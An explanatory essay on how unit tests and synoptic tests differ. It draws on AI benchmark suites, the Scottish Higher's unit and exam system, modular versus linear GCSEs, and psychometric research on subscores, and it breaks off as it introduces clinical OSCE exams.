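# Unit Tests and Synoptic Tests of AI Capability

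## What is a synoptic test, and how does it differ from a set of unit tests?

A synoptic test requires a candidate to use knowledge and skills from across a whole course or field together. A unit test covers one part of a course, or one sub-skill, apart from the rest. Schools and exam boards have long argued over how to balance the two. The same argument now arises over AI systems, which researchers often score on separate abilities, although the people who use those scores usually want to know whether a system can do a complete piece of work. (Programmers also use the phrase "unit test", for a small program that checks one piece of software. "Automated code test" is a clearer name for that.)

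Suppose a pupil has passed separate unit tests on algebra, graphs and calculus, where the title of each paper showed which technique to use. The pupil then meets this problem. A farmer has 100 metres of fencing and wants to enclose a rectangular field against a long straight wall, so that only three sides need a fence. What is the largest possible area? The wording mentions no branch of mathematics, so the pupil has to work out which techniques to use. The first step is to write the area in algebra. If the two sides running out from the wall each measure x metres, the third measures 100 − 2x, and the area is x(100 − 2x). The pupil then has to see that the task is to find a maximum, which calculus will find and a graph will show. The answer is 1,250 square metres, at x = 25.

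A language model can be in the same position. Suppose it has scored well on separate tests of reading comprehension, writing short pieces of code, and planning, and a clinic then asks it for a working program to manage appointments. This is a whole task, which means that it needs several sub-skills and the system must decide for itself which to use and in what order. If the model misreads one line of the clinic's request, the mistake carries into the plan and then into the code, which runs without errors but books two patients into the same slot.

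### How a benchmark suite produces one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark suite is a collection of benchmarks, each aimed at a different sub-skill, and its makers often average the results into one score.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, a current suite of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category makes up a quarter of the total score. For several evaluations, the score is the share of tasks that a model gets right at the first attempt, pooled over repeated runs. Other results must be converted before they can be averaged. In AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated business projects, language models judge each submission against a checklist and compare it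 with rival submissions. The company turns the results into an Elo rating, the kind of scale used in chess, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 enters the average as 0.25.

Models with very different strengths can have the same average score. Sebastian Raschka gives Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Its average is 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same average but twice the science score. Artificial Analysis calls the index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" and warns that it may not apply directly to every use. A buyer who picks the top-ranked model for a particular job is making a stronger assumption, that the average predicts performance on that job.

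An average is a compensatory rule, under which strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. Under a conjunctive rule, a candidate must pass every part. A candidate with marks of 80, 80 and 20 averages 60, so if the pass mark is 50, they pass under the compensatory rule and fail under the conjunctive one. The Scottish Higher applied a conjunctive rule to its unit tests from 1999 to 2018, while a separate course assessment determined the grade. The Intelligence Index is compensatory across its nine evaluations, but some of them apply conjunctive rules within a task. In GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long professional documents, an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task, and the 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total. In AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office software, a model that breaks one guardrail scores zero on the task, however many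 objectives it has achieved.

A suite of separate tests can still contain long, complex tasks. An AA-Briefcase task can take a model 500 turns. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and has to decide which of the source files matter. But Artificial Analysis splits each multi-week project into independent runs. A model does not carry its own earlier work forward, and for later weeks every model may receive the same reference files. Because a mistake in week one therefore cannot affect the work in week three, each task is a unit test relative to the whole project, even though it is a complete task in itself.

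Whether something counts as a unit test depends on the larger capability one has in mind. The problems in GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school mathematics, require reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic, even though the benchmark appears to test a single skill.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is how far the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. In *Section J* of its rules for exam boards, Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, ties validity to the intended use of the results. For example, Ofqual says that if the main use of the geography GCSE, an exam taken at about sixteen, is to let pupils go on to geography at A level, one should ask whether it prepares them for that. The same score can therefore support one conclusion well and another badly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) judges GSM8K a generally valid measure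 of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but asks for more care when people interpret it as a measure of logical reasoning.

Reliability is how consistent a score would be if the test were repeated with different tasks or markers. Ofqual's *Appendix 1* mentions a student who loses marks because one marker dislikes an unusual style, or who struggles with the wording of one essay title. Ofqual treats reliability as necessary for validity. Reliability alone is not sufficient, because a test can produce the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing.

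Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity. Developers defined the ability being tested as a composite of several sub-abilities in 61.2% of cases, but fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers from 2024 or earlier and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the last figure probably understates how often testers use such tasks now. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, measuring each sub-component separately, which makes scores easier to interpret. But a developer who did only that would have a set of unit tests and no direct evidence about the composite ability.

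### What examiners have meant by "synoptic"

In the 1990s English exam boards increasingly offered A levels, the exams pupils take at about eighteen, in modules, each with its own test. Critics worried that pupils would collect modules without gaining an overview of the subject. Helen Patrick (2005) points out in *Synoptic assessment* that nobody had shown that pupils on traditional courses gained one either. The regulators' remedy was synoptic assessment, which the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, Ofqual's predecessor, required in every A level from 2000, normally for 20% of the marks. It defined synoptic assessment as testing candidates' "understanding of the connections between the different elements of a subject".

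Patrick compared the official criteria for 24 subject areas and found that this phrase allowed many interpretations. In their definitions, 18 subjects referred to links or connections, 16 to integration or drawing together, and 15 to applying what pupils had learned. In their suggestions for testing, 11 mentioned new contexts or unfamiliar material, and seven mentioned selecting or drawing on appropriate material. Patrick sorted the criteria alone in an exploratory desk study, and cautioned that the same words may mean different things to specialists in different subjects.

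The exam papers differed more than the wording did. In mathematics, a later module met the requirement if it used methods from an earlier one, which most good mathematics modules do anyway. Patrick concluded that the subject had in effect defined synoptic assessment as "doing mathematics". In business studies, all three exam boards set a written paper on a case study with documents, tables and balance sheets, and some questions asked candidates to recommend a strategic plan. Two boards released the case material in advance, so candidates could review the course with their teachers and work out which parts were relevant to the case. Candidates of the third board, AQA, had to do this during the exam.

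Later definitions are no more precise. In its *Foundation Certificate qualification level assessment guidance* (2026), Ofqual asks for tasks in which learners select and combine relevant material from across the course, and for tasks in which they develop an extended line of reasoning. A single task may do only one of these, so a long argument about one topic can count towards the requirement. Research has not settled the definition because there is little of it. In *Defining and operationalising synoptic assessment* (2021), Constantinou searched the major academic databases for the term and found four related resources.

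### Five things a final test may add

The official definition for English apprenticeships, which Gatsby quotes in a report on technical education, includes three requirements: covering the full range of knowledge and skills, combining different strands, and using them in different contexts. A final test may add retention over time, breadth, choosing the relevant skill, combining skills, and using them in an unfamiliar setting, but it can include some of these without the others.

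Retention is the simplest. A pupil who passed the algebra test in October may have forgotten the algebra by May, and a May exam will reveal this even if it repeats the October questions word for word. This hardly applies to a language model, whose weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same between tests unless its developer changes them. The nearest equivalent is retaining an early instruction throughout a long task. Breadth means coverage, which a complete set of unit tests also provides.

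Choosing and joining are easy to confuse. A pupil who can differentiate any function on request fails at choosing if they don't see that the fencing problem calls for differentiation. Joining means using the result of one step in the next. The pupil must write the area in terms of x alone before using calculus, and a slip in the algebra makes the answer wrong even if the calculus is correct. A teacher can separate the two by adding "use calculus" to the question, which removes most of the choosing but leaves the joining.

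Unfamiliarity matters because a pupil who has practised twenty fencing problems can do the twenty-first by routine. A model whose training data contained the benchmark's tasks has a similar advantage, so its score will overstate how well it handles new ones.

| Test | Retention | Breadth | Choosing | Joining | Unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, each sat straight after its unit | No | Yes, as a set | Little | No | Seldom |
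| Long final exam of unrelated short questions | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Depends on the questions |
| Later mathematics module | For the methods it reuses | Partial | Some | Yes | Seldom |
| Business case study, released in advance | Yes | Yes | Mostly before the exam | Yes | Partly |
| Business case study, unseen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An exam made up of unrelated short questions is hard to classify. In his 1996 review of qualifications for 16- to 19-year-olds, Ron Dearing accepted the view that traditional end-of-course exams were already synoptic because they sampled the whole syllabus. That is correct if "synoptic" means broad, but a broad exam may not require pupils to combine what they learned in different units. Suppose a team of pupils, each of whom has studied only one unit, divides up the paper and works without conferring. If the team can get full marks, no question required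 combining units, and the total is only an average of unit scores from a later date. The same team would be stuck on the fencing problem, because the pupil who knows calculus would never see the equation written by the pupil who knows algebra. Real papers usually fall somewhere in between. Dearing observed that questions in traditional exams tended to encourage or allow connections, although no rule required them. City & Guilds, which awards technical qualifications, assesses breadth and integration separately. Its candidates sit a theory exam with questions from across the compulsory content, and also complete a synoptic assignment in which they apply that content "in an integrated way".

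### Difficulty and information

A test can require all five things and still provide no new information about the models. Suppose every model scores 20 points lower on whole tasks than on the average of its unit tests. The whole tasks are harder, which matters to anyone who needs to know how often a model will succeed, but once we know the size of the drop, we can predict every whole-task score exactly from the unit scores. Now suppose two models have identical unit scores, but one repeatedly completes twice as many whole tasks as the other, even on new tasks and with different markers. The whole tasks then provide information about the models that no formula could extract from the unit scores.

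The combination gap is the difference between the score on a whole task and the score predicted from its parts by a stated rule. The rule matters because averaging the part scores can give a very different prediction from requiring success on every part. Reliability also matters, because a gap that disappears when the tester swaps in new tasks was only noise.

In 2005, Patrick listed two questions as open: whether candidates tended to get worse marks on synoptic units, and how well those units correlated with the others, compared with the correlations among the others. Lower marks would show only that synoptic units were harder. Correlations are more relevant to whether a whole-task score contains information that the unit scores lack, which definitions cannot settle. Researchers now apply similar reasoning to AI. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*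 (2026), benchmarks that measure the same capability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with benchmarks that measure other capabilities (discriminant validity). If whole-task scores rise and fall with the unit scores, testers could skip the whole tasks, apart from an occasional check on how far scores drop.

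## How did the Scottish Higher use unit tests and a final exam?

The Higher is the standard qualification for entry to Scottish universities. Most candidates are sixteen or seventeen, and university applicants usually have four or five Highers, each in a different subject. From 1999 to 2018, the Higher combined unit tests with a course assessment, which was mainly a final exam. UCAS, the British university admissions service, describes this assessment as "synoptic".

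The Higher combined unit tests with a final exam because Scotland merged two systems. Colleges taught courses in separate units, while schools prepared pupils for external exams. In 1994 the government announced a single system for both, called Higher Still, which took the units from the colleges and the external assessment from the schools. The National Qualifications Steering Group's *Review of Initial Implementation of New National Qualifications*, written for Scottish ministers in 2001, describes this history. It also says that the government never consulted anyone on the decision to have teachers assess the units and outsiders assess the course.

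### How a course worked

A course generally consisted of three units of 40 hours each, plus another 40 hours for revision, exam preparation and drawing the units together. At the end of a unit the teacher set a test, marked it and recorded a pass or a fail. Most schools took these tests from the National Assessment Bank, a national collection of ready-made papers, though they could write their own. Pupils who failed could try again, and had to repeat only the outcomes they had failed. (An outcome is one of the things a pupil must be able to do by the end of the unit, such as "use basic differentiation".)

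Pupils took the course assessment at the end of the course. Markers outside the school graded it from A to C, with a D grade added later, and unit results did not affect the grade. But the rule for the award was conjunctive, so a pupil had to pass every unit as well as the course assessment. Marking within the exam was compensatory, so marks gained on one question could make up for marks lost on another.

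Higher Mathematics shows how the two kinds of test differed in content. The Scottish Qualifications Authority, which ran the exams, described the requirements of each unit as "statements of basic competence" in its course specification, *Mathematics Higher* (2002). The exam lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes, over two papers, and tested whether candidates could retain what they had learned and integrate it across the units. Some questions were short checks of knowledge, while others were longer problems in which candidates had to work out what was relevant, choose a strategy, carry it out and explain the answer.

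A question that draws on two units might ask for which values of k the curve y = x³ + kx² + 3x has no stationary points, which are points where the curve is flat. In the Mathematics 1 unit, pupils learned to find stationary points by differentiating, which here gives 3x² + 2kx + 3, and setting the result equal to zero. In Mathematics 2, they learned that a quadratic ax² + bx + c has no real roots when b² − 4ac is negative. Here b² − 4ac is 4k² − 36, which is negative when k is between −3 and 3. A pupil who could do both procedures when asked might still stop after the first, without seeing that the second would finish the problem.

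### Why Scotland wanted both

The Steering Group intended the unit tests to check that pupils had reached a minimum level in everything the unit covered, and to show teachers where pupils were struggling while there was still time to help. It also wanted the tests to let adults build up a course over several years, and to give some credit to pupils who later failed the exam.

The Group said the exam required candidates to "retain, consolidate and where appropriate integrate" what they had learned in the units. It had found some misunderstanding about how unit and exam results were related, and explained that good unit results did not guarantee a good exam result. A pupil might manage individual tasks at one point in the year but be unable to remember or combine them at the end of the course.

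This argument rests on the purposes of the two tests. The surveys the Group summarised collected opinions. In one, 36% of parents called the internal tests a poor indicator of the final exam. In another, half of teachers thought the Assessment Bank papers did not prepare pupils adequately for the exam. Neither survey compared the same pupils' unit and exam marks.

The exam was also meant to set the grade and hold every school to the same standard. The unit tests already checked a wide range of content, so the exam did not have to cover the whole course, and the reformers had shortened it for that reason. A pupil who had never understood one topic might not be asked about it in the exam, but would probably be tested on it in a unit test. Some schools worried that shorter exams were less reliable, and that one poor performance would now lower a grade more.

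In the 2010s SQA adopted the term "added value" for what the course assessment contributed beyond the units, and defined it as breadth, challenge and application. In its specification for Higher Graphic Communication, SQA (2016) requires the course assessment to address "one or more" of the three, so an exam that was simply harder than the unit tests would qualify, even if no question combined two units. SQA says in *Assessment in National Courses and Units* (2020) that breadth, challenge and application make a course "more than the sum of its parts". That fairly describes application across the course, but not extra difficulty alone.

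### What a pass in a unit meant

The fullest account of the scoring rules is SQA's *Internal Unit Assessment in National Courses* (2016). For this study, SQA reviewed its own guidance and held discussions at 29 meetings of its subject support teams, which include teachers and lecturers. Between October 2015 and January 2016 it also ran an online survey of practitioners, and one question drew 2,884 responses. The study mainly covers National 4 and National 5, the two levels below the Higher, but SQA considered much of the discussion relevant to the Higher.

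SQA's guidance had always required evidence that a pupil had met every outcome, and every criterion within it, to pass a unit. The Assessment Bank papers were often more lenient. One had a pass mark of 12 out of 25, and its instructions to teachers stated that a pupil did not have to succeed on each criterion in each content area. The study found no explanation of why 12 marks should be enough to infer that a pupil had met all the criteria.

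Suppose a test gives five marks for each of five skills. A pupil who scores 5, 5, 2, 0 and 0 passes with 12 marks out of 25, despite scoring nothing on two of the skills. Another pupil scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, and passes with 18. If the rule instead requires at least three marks on every skill, both pupils fail, and the second has to repeat the last skill despite being competent at the other four.

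A similar change came with the new courses, which began with National 4 and National 5 in 2013 and then reached the Higher. Most of the new support packs dropped the overall pass mark and described what a pupil had to do to meet each separate standard. The written rule had hardly changed, but the packs made it much harder to overlook, and many teachers believed that SQA had brought in a harsher rule with more standards. SQA compared 46 subjects at National 5 with their predecessors and found that the average number of standards per course had fallen from 23 to 18.

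The course assessment remained compensatory, and a candidate could get a C with half the answers wrong. Support-team members suggested that some candidates could pass the course assessment but could not meet every standard in a unit, and the award required both. A small number defended the requirement to meet every standard, saying it ensured that pupils had acquired all the necessary skills. Most thought it put too much pressure on teachers and candidates, and some described continual reassessment for the last few unmet standards.

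So a unit test could be harder to pass than the exam, even though its questions were easier. A pupil might fail a unit because of one persistent weakness that they could have made up for on other questions in the exam.

### What the unit results told teachers

Many support-team members told SQA in meetings that unit assessment gave them no information about how a pupil might do in the course assessment, though SQA does not give a number. In 88.7% of 2,287 responses to the online survey, respondents said that unit assessment had worked badly in their subject. But when SQA asked about the effects of having to meet every standard, most of the answers concerned time, workload and the volume of testing. Only 5.6% were about the rule not reflecting the requirements of the course assessment.

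The school recorded the same three passes for every pupil who had completed the units. Some of these pupils went on to get an A and others failed, and nobody could have predicted which from the recorded results. A mark out of 25 from the first attempt might have predicted the exam much better. The teachers' complaint is good evidence that a pass at a minimum standard is a poor predictor of a pupil's eventual grade. It is much weaker evidence that separate tests cannot predict performance on the whole course, because Scotland used the tests in a way that made prediction difficult.

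In a 2008 consultation, the government acknowledged that pass/fail units had little credibility and suggested grading them from A to C. Of those who replied, 51% agreed and 43% disagreed, while 51% did not want graded units to count towards the final award. The model that planners approved in 2010 kept the units ungraded.

Schools also had another way to estimate results, a mock exam called a "prelim" that pupils sit before the real one. In the first years of the system, inspectors found that two-thirds of departments used prelims to help with estimates, appeals and internal assessment. Unit passes were also incomplete evidence under the appeals rules. The Steering Group thought that, ideally, a school appealing for a C should need to show success in the unit tests together with "some limited evidence" that the pupil could combine what they had learned across the course.

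### Passing every unit and failing the exam

SQA's *Annual Statistical Report 2003* (2004) records that 93% of entries for Higher-level units ended in a pass, while 72% of entries for Higher courses earned an A, B or C. These figures are not directly comparable, because some people took units without entering for a course, and a candidate who passed one unit did not necessarily pass all three.

In 2003, a pupil who passed all the units of a Higher but narrowly failed the external assessment received a "compensatory" A at Intermediate 2, the level below, according to the Scottish Executive's *Examination Results (SQA) In Scottish Schools* (2003). SQA counted 15,884 of these awards at Higher that year, or 10% of course entries. The total number of candidates who passed the units but failed the exam may have been larger, because another 18% of entries led to neither a pass nor a compensatory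 award, and some of those candidates may have passed the units and then failed the exam by a wider margin.

Higher English attracted the most attention. In September 2003, the education newspaper Tes reported in *One in four doomed to fail English* that 26% of that year's candidates had received no award and a further 14.8% had received a compensatory A. Of the roughly four in ten who failed, only those with a compensatory A had certainly passed their units. SQA's statistical report gives slightly better final figures, with 62% passing and 14% receiving the compensatory award, probably because some candidates had since won appeals.

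The causes of those results had little to do with combining skills. Teachers had predicted that a quarter of their candidates would fall below the standard, and one in four candidates scored 30% or less. Schools said that parents pressed them to enter pupils for the Higher, and the compensatory award made a narrow failure matter less. A commentator in Tes' *What do we do with the problem paper?* said that internal assessment was partly meant to help pupils and teachers choose a realistic level, and did not appear to be working.

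The compensatory award also started an argument about what a set of unit passes was worth. SQA first gave these candidates a C at the lower level, then raised it to an A after teachers called the C unfair. In Tes' *SQA 'phoney' passes row*, Mike Russell, then the Scottish National Party's education spokesman, objected that the new award could present "a significant failure" as a success.

### Why might this happen?

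Pupils who could carry out each procedure but could not combine them would pass the units and fail the exam. So would many others.

SQA's notional boundary for a C was 50%. A pupil who scored 12 out of 25 in each of three unit tests would have 48% overall. If the exam consisted of exactly the same questions and the pupil had forgotten nothing, they would again score about 48% and narrowly fail, even though no question combined two units.

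The exam questions were also harder. In Higher Mathematics, SQA designed the papers so that about 60% of the marks were available for work at grade C standard, with the rest for more complex work. A candidate who could do only the grade C work, and who needed half of all the marks, had to earn 50 of those 60 marks, or 83%. If 48% was enough to pass a unit test pitched at the same standard, a pupil could be far from ready for the exam after passing every unit. (The pass mark of 12 out of 25 comes from a single paper, which may not have been typical or even in mathematics, so this calculation shows how large the difference could have been and no more.)

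Resits add to the problem. A second attempt gives a pupil another chance to be lucky with the questions, and a pupil who has to repeat only one outcome can revise just for that. After a successful resit, the pupil's record looks the same as that of someone who passed everything easily the first time.

Forgetting is part of the official explanation, and comparing subjects could have helped to test it. In some subjects pupils took the units one after another, so months might pass between the first unit test and the exam. In others they studied the units in parallel and took all three tests shortly before the exam. If forgetting were the main cause, pupils in the first kind of subject should more often have passed the units and failed the exam. The Steering Group described both arrangements but did not compare their results, and a fair comparison would have to allow for some subjects being harder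 than others.

Exam conditions probably mattered less in the early years than one might expect. Most Assessment Bank papers were designed to take an hour or less, and teachers usually supervised unit tests and did not allow books. But the final exam was longer, and pupils complained of sitting too many exams in a short period. After the redesign, many support packs set no time limit for unit tests, so pupils had less practice at working under time pressure.

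Chance also affected who received the compensatory award, because it went to candidates who had narrowly failed. With different questions or a different marker, some of them would have passed, and some who had just passed would have received the award instead.

Trouble combining units may still have been an important cause, particularly in problems like the one about stationary points, but pass rates cannot separate it from the other causes. To separate them, an examiner would have to give the same pupils both single-unit and combined-unit questions, on the same day and under the same conditions, with equally hard steps. Any remaining difference in marks would be much better evidence of trouble combining units.

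### The end of compulsory unit tests

In September 2016 John Swinney, Scotland's Deputy First Minister, announced that units and unit assessments would be removed from three levels of qualification. SQA's *Changes to assessment of National Courses* schedules the change for 2017–18 at National 5, 2018–19 at Higher and 2019–20 at Advanced Higher. Accounts that describe three compulsory unit tests as part of the Higher are out of date.

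The Scottish Government removed the unit tests to reduce teachers' workload. In its *Action on teacher workload confirmed*, Swinney said that the change would give teachers more time to teach, and that a strengthened final exam and externally assessed coursework would replace the tests. He did not argue that the tests measured the wrong things.

The 2018 reform resembles one of two options for reducing testing that the Steering Group asked ministers to consult on in 2001. Under that option, a pupil would earn the course award through the external assessment alone, and unit certificates would be optional. Under the other, a pupil who passed every unit would receive an ungraded award and could sit an exam to obtain a grade.

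The Group had also considered counting unit test marks towards the final grade, including a version in which a pupil could fail a unit and still pass overall. It noted that such a pupil might lack competence in a key part of the course, but conceded that the same is true of any system that requires only an overall pass mark, as the Higher now does.

| | Passing a unit | Passing the course assessment | Receiving the award |
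|---|---|---|---|
| Original courses, from 1999 | Every criterion on paper, but an overall mark in some tests | Enough marks in total | Every unit and the course assessment |
| Redesigned courses, until 2018 | Usually every standard, judged separately | Enough marks in total | Every unit and the course assessment |
| From 2018–19 | No compulsory units | Enough marks in total | Course assessment only |

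After the units were removed, the course assessment had to test more of the course. SQA lengthened or revised exams and coursework, and in some subjects added a new component. In its report on the first year of the new Highers, SQA (2019) warned that exams in some subjects now sampled more of the course, so gaps in a pupil's knowledge would affect their results.

The attainment rate at Higher fell by 2.0 percentage points that year, to 74.8%. This fall does not measure the effect of removing the unit tests. Dropping a requirement should make an award easier to obtain, but wider exams may make it harder, and the candidates change from year to year. SQA monitored how the longer papers and other changes affected candidates and identified no significant impact.

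Most courses assess coursework, such as an assignment, a project or a performance, as well as an exam. The grade depends on the total marks, so strong coursework can make up for some weakness in the exam. In Higher Accounting, for example, the exam counts for 67% and an assignment for 33%, according to SQA's *How National Courses are assessed*. Candidates tend to do slightly better in coursework, which SQA attributes to their having a choice of topic and working on it during the year. Units are still compulsory at National 4 and below, where pupils have to pass all of them.

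Units may return to the Higher in another form. Qualifications Scotland, which has replaced SQA, said in 2026 that it was exploring a modular approach for National 5, Higher and Advanced Higher, and that it wanted to reduce over-reliance on written exams. Tes (2025) had reported a target of 2032 for the reformed Higher. According to Qualifications Scotland's *Qualifications review and reform*, design work will run until 2028 and the first new qualifications will appear from 2031, starting with levels below the Higher. Work on the Higher has not begun, so it is too early to know whether pupils would have to pass every module, or whether a final test would again combine material from different modules.

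## Do examinations show that whole-task tests measure something extra?

When England made synoptic assessment compulsory in A levels in 2000, nobody had shown that it would measure anything the module tests did not, or that pupils on traditional courses had the overview that critics thought modular pupils lacked. Critics also suspected that modular courses were too easy, because pupils could take one module at a time and resit any that went badly.

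In his 1996 review, Dearing proposed that the final exam in a modular A level should carry at least 30% of the marks, half of them for questions on the whole syllabus. The final rule kept 15% as the minimum for these synoptic questions and made 20% the norm. Synoptic assessment had to come in the second half of the A level, normally as an external exam at the end of the course, though the authorities later relaxed the timing. With 20% of the marks on synoptic questions, a candidate could get none of those marks and still score 80%, so an A-level grade is weak evidence of whether its holder could connect the parts of a subject. Researchers would have had to compare candidates' synoptic marks with their marks on other modules to find out whether the synoptic marks added anything, and Patrick still listed that comparison as an open question in 2005.

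### Modular and linear GCSEs

GCSEs allowed a different comparison because, for some years, schools could enter pupils for either modular courses, with tests spread over two years, or linear courses, with all the exams in one session, usually at the end. If preparing for a single session gave pupils a better grasp of the subject, linear pupils should have got higher grades than modular pupils of the same ability.

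Vidal Rodeiro and Nádas, in *Effects of modularisation* (2010), compared the two routes using results from OCR, one of England's exam boards. They had two years of results in mathematics and six in English, with 71,403 English candidates in 2004 and 42,132 in 2009. In English the linear pupils were stronger on average, so the researchers adjusted for gender and general attainment, which for most years meant a pupil's average GCSE grade. Linear pupils still did slightly better. In 2004 a boy's odds of getting a B or above were 1.13 times as high on the linear route, and a girl's were 1.34 times as high. At those odds, a pupil with a 50% chance of a B or above on the modular route would have a 53% chance on the linear route if a boy, and 57% if a girl.

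Modular pupils got the higher grades in mathematics, where they also made more use of the modular timetable than in English. Fewer than 20% of entries came in the final session for all but one of the mathematics modules, while most candidates sat the final session for four of the five English units. If modular courses fragmented learning, one would expect modular pupils to do worse in the subject where they spread their modules out more. Vidal Rodeiro and Nádas mention the suggestion that regular targets and feedback help modular pupils to learn more.

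Age and experience mattered too, but not consistently. Among modular English pupils in 2005, a girl with a C average had a 35% chance of at least a C in English if she completed the course in January of the second year, and an 88% chance if she waited until June. This was one of the largest effects in the study. Immaturity alone does not explain this gap well, because pupils who took the whole linear course early were more likely to get at least a C than similar pupils who waited. In mathematics, marks were higher in the early sessions. Schools decide when to enter each pupil, and their reasons probably affected these results.

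Resits are just as hard to interpret. Most pupils who retook a unit got a higher mark, and between 25% and 65% improved their grade, depending on the unit. But among pupils in 2008 with an A average, the chance of an A or above in English was 75% for those who had resat nothing, 66% for those who had resat one unit and 57% for those who had resat two. The better mark always counted, so resitting is unlikely to have lowered anyone's grade. The pupils who resat were probably the ones who found English difficult.

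In a much larger comparison from Oxford University and Ofqual, *Examination Reform*, Baird, Caro and colleagues (2019) analysed the GCSE results of 5.14 million pupils in English, mathematics and science between 2007 and 2014. Their main models adjusted for factors including pupils' test results at age eleven, gender, special educational needs and entitlement to free school meals. Counting each pupil's best result in a year, they found almost no difference between modular and linear courses in English and combined science. Modular pupils were about a thirtieth of a grade behind in mathematics and just under a tenth of a grade ahead in separate sciences, where few linear courses were available. Baird, Ahmed and colleagues (2013) had also concluded in an earlier review, *Research evidence relating to proposals for reform of the GCSE*, that modular exams were not consistently easier.

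Similar grades do not prove that pupils learned equally well. From 2011, exam boards set GCSE grades by a method meant to keep results comparable between boards and years. If the method worked, two groups with similar earlier results would tend to get similar grades, even if one group understood the subject better. In most years a subject was also almost entirely modular or almost entirely linear, so other changes between years could have hidden an effect. And the database did not record how often modular pupils resat units before receiving a grade.

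Results at A level are a better check, because pupils took those exams about two years later. Baird and colleagues compared pupils who had done equally well at age eleven, and found that most differences in A-level grades between those who had taken modular and linear GCSEs were smaller than a tenth of a grade. If the linear GCSE had given pupils an overview that helped with later study, they should have got higher A-level grades. But only 12% of the English pupils and 8% of the mathematics pupils went on to an A level in the same subject, so the comparison leaves out most GCSE pupils.

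Both studies mainly compare when pupils took their tests. On OCR's English course, both groups sat the same units, and pupils counted as linear if they sat them all in one session, so neither group had to combine material in a way that the other did not. The national data have a similar limitation, because a linear exam can consist of unrelated questions, and a modular course can include a synoptic paper, as the A level did. The results are evidence against the fear that testing in pieces leaves pupils much weaker. As with the Scottish Higher, researchers would have to keep the date the same and change the questions to learn what synoptic questions measure.

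England returned to linear GCSEs anyway. In her foreword to the summary of the Oxford study, Sally Collier, then Ofqual's chief regulator, concluded that linear GCSEs were more suitable in the educational context at the time. The advantages Baird and colleagues identified were largely practical, such as lower costs and simpler grading.

### What a score on one part adds to the total

Many exams report a subscore for each part, so that candidates know what to work on. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of tests, have asked when these subscores contain information that the total lacks. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed that a science subscore, for example, adds value only if it estimates the candidate's true science score more accurately than the total mark does. The true score is the average mark the candidate would get over a great many equivalent science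 papers.

A student's total score can be a better guide to their ability in science than their science score, because the science score is based on fewer questions and luck affects it more. If students who do well in reading and mathematics usually do well in science too, their answers in those subjects are also evidence of their ability in science.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, give figures for an American exam for future primary school teachers, which has four parts of 30 questions each. In the table, 0 means an estimate is no better than assuming every candidate is average, and 1 means it is perfect.

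| Part of the exam | Accuracy of an estimate from the part's own score | Accuracy of an estimate from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only mathematics passes. The total is a better indicator of a candidate's ability in science than the science mark.

The separate mathematics score can show a tutor a serious weakness that the total hides. Suppose a candidate scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4. The subscore's reliability is 0.85, so the estimate of their true score moves 85% of the way from the average to their own mark, which gives 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4), or 13.1. The same candidate's total is 75, close to the average of 78.6, and estimating their true mathematics score from the total alone gives 18.3.

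Useful subscores are uncommon. Sinharay had earlier applied Haberman's rule to 25 exams, and Sinharay and colleagues report that 16 of them had no subscore that passed. Parts usually fail because they are too short to be reliable or because candidates' scores on them closely follow their scores on the rest of the exam. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, put the two conditions into an approximate formula:

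value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation

The correlation here is between the part and the rest of the exam, corrected for the unreliability of both. A subscore is worth reporting if its value is above 1. A part with a reliability of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.70 with the rest has a value of 1.11, so it passes. If the correlation rises to 0.95, the value drops to 0.95 and the part fails, even though its reliability is unchanged. If the correlation stays at 0.70 but a shorter test reduces the reliability to 0.60, the value is 0.99 and the part narrowly fails.

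Experts may also see more separate skills in a subject than the scores can distinguish. A committee identified seven areas of performance for iSkills, a test of how well people use information technology. Researchers who analysed the results found a single factor, meaning candidates' scores in the different areas rose and fell together, so the test reports only an overall score.

A skill that fails Haberman's rule may still differ from the others, because a longer test of it might pass. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the rule also does not account for how its figures vary from one sample of candidates to another. Close results are therefore uncertain, such as Reading's in the teachers' exam, which missed by only 0.01.

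The total in these studies is a sum of marks on separate questions, not a score on a whole task, so the research cannot show whether whole tasks measure something extra. It does help explain why an exam of unrelated questions can work well for people. If candidates who are strong in one skill tend to be strong in the others, almost any large sample of questions will rank them in roughly the same order.

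Haberman's idea could be reversed to test a synoptic paper, which would add value if it predicted candidates' marks on another synoptic paper better than their unit scores did. But whole tasks take a long time. In three hours a candidate might answer sixty short questions or work through two case studies, and a mark based on two cases depends heavily on which cases come up. A synoptic paper could therefore measure a distinct ability and still predict no better than unit scores, because it contained too few tasks.

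### Checklists and experts' ratings

Practical exams for doctors provide more direct evidence, because examiners can mark the same performance both in pieces and as a whole. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates carry out a task at each of a series of stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Examiners may tick off particular actions on a checklist, give an overall rating, or both.

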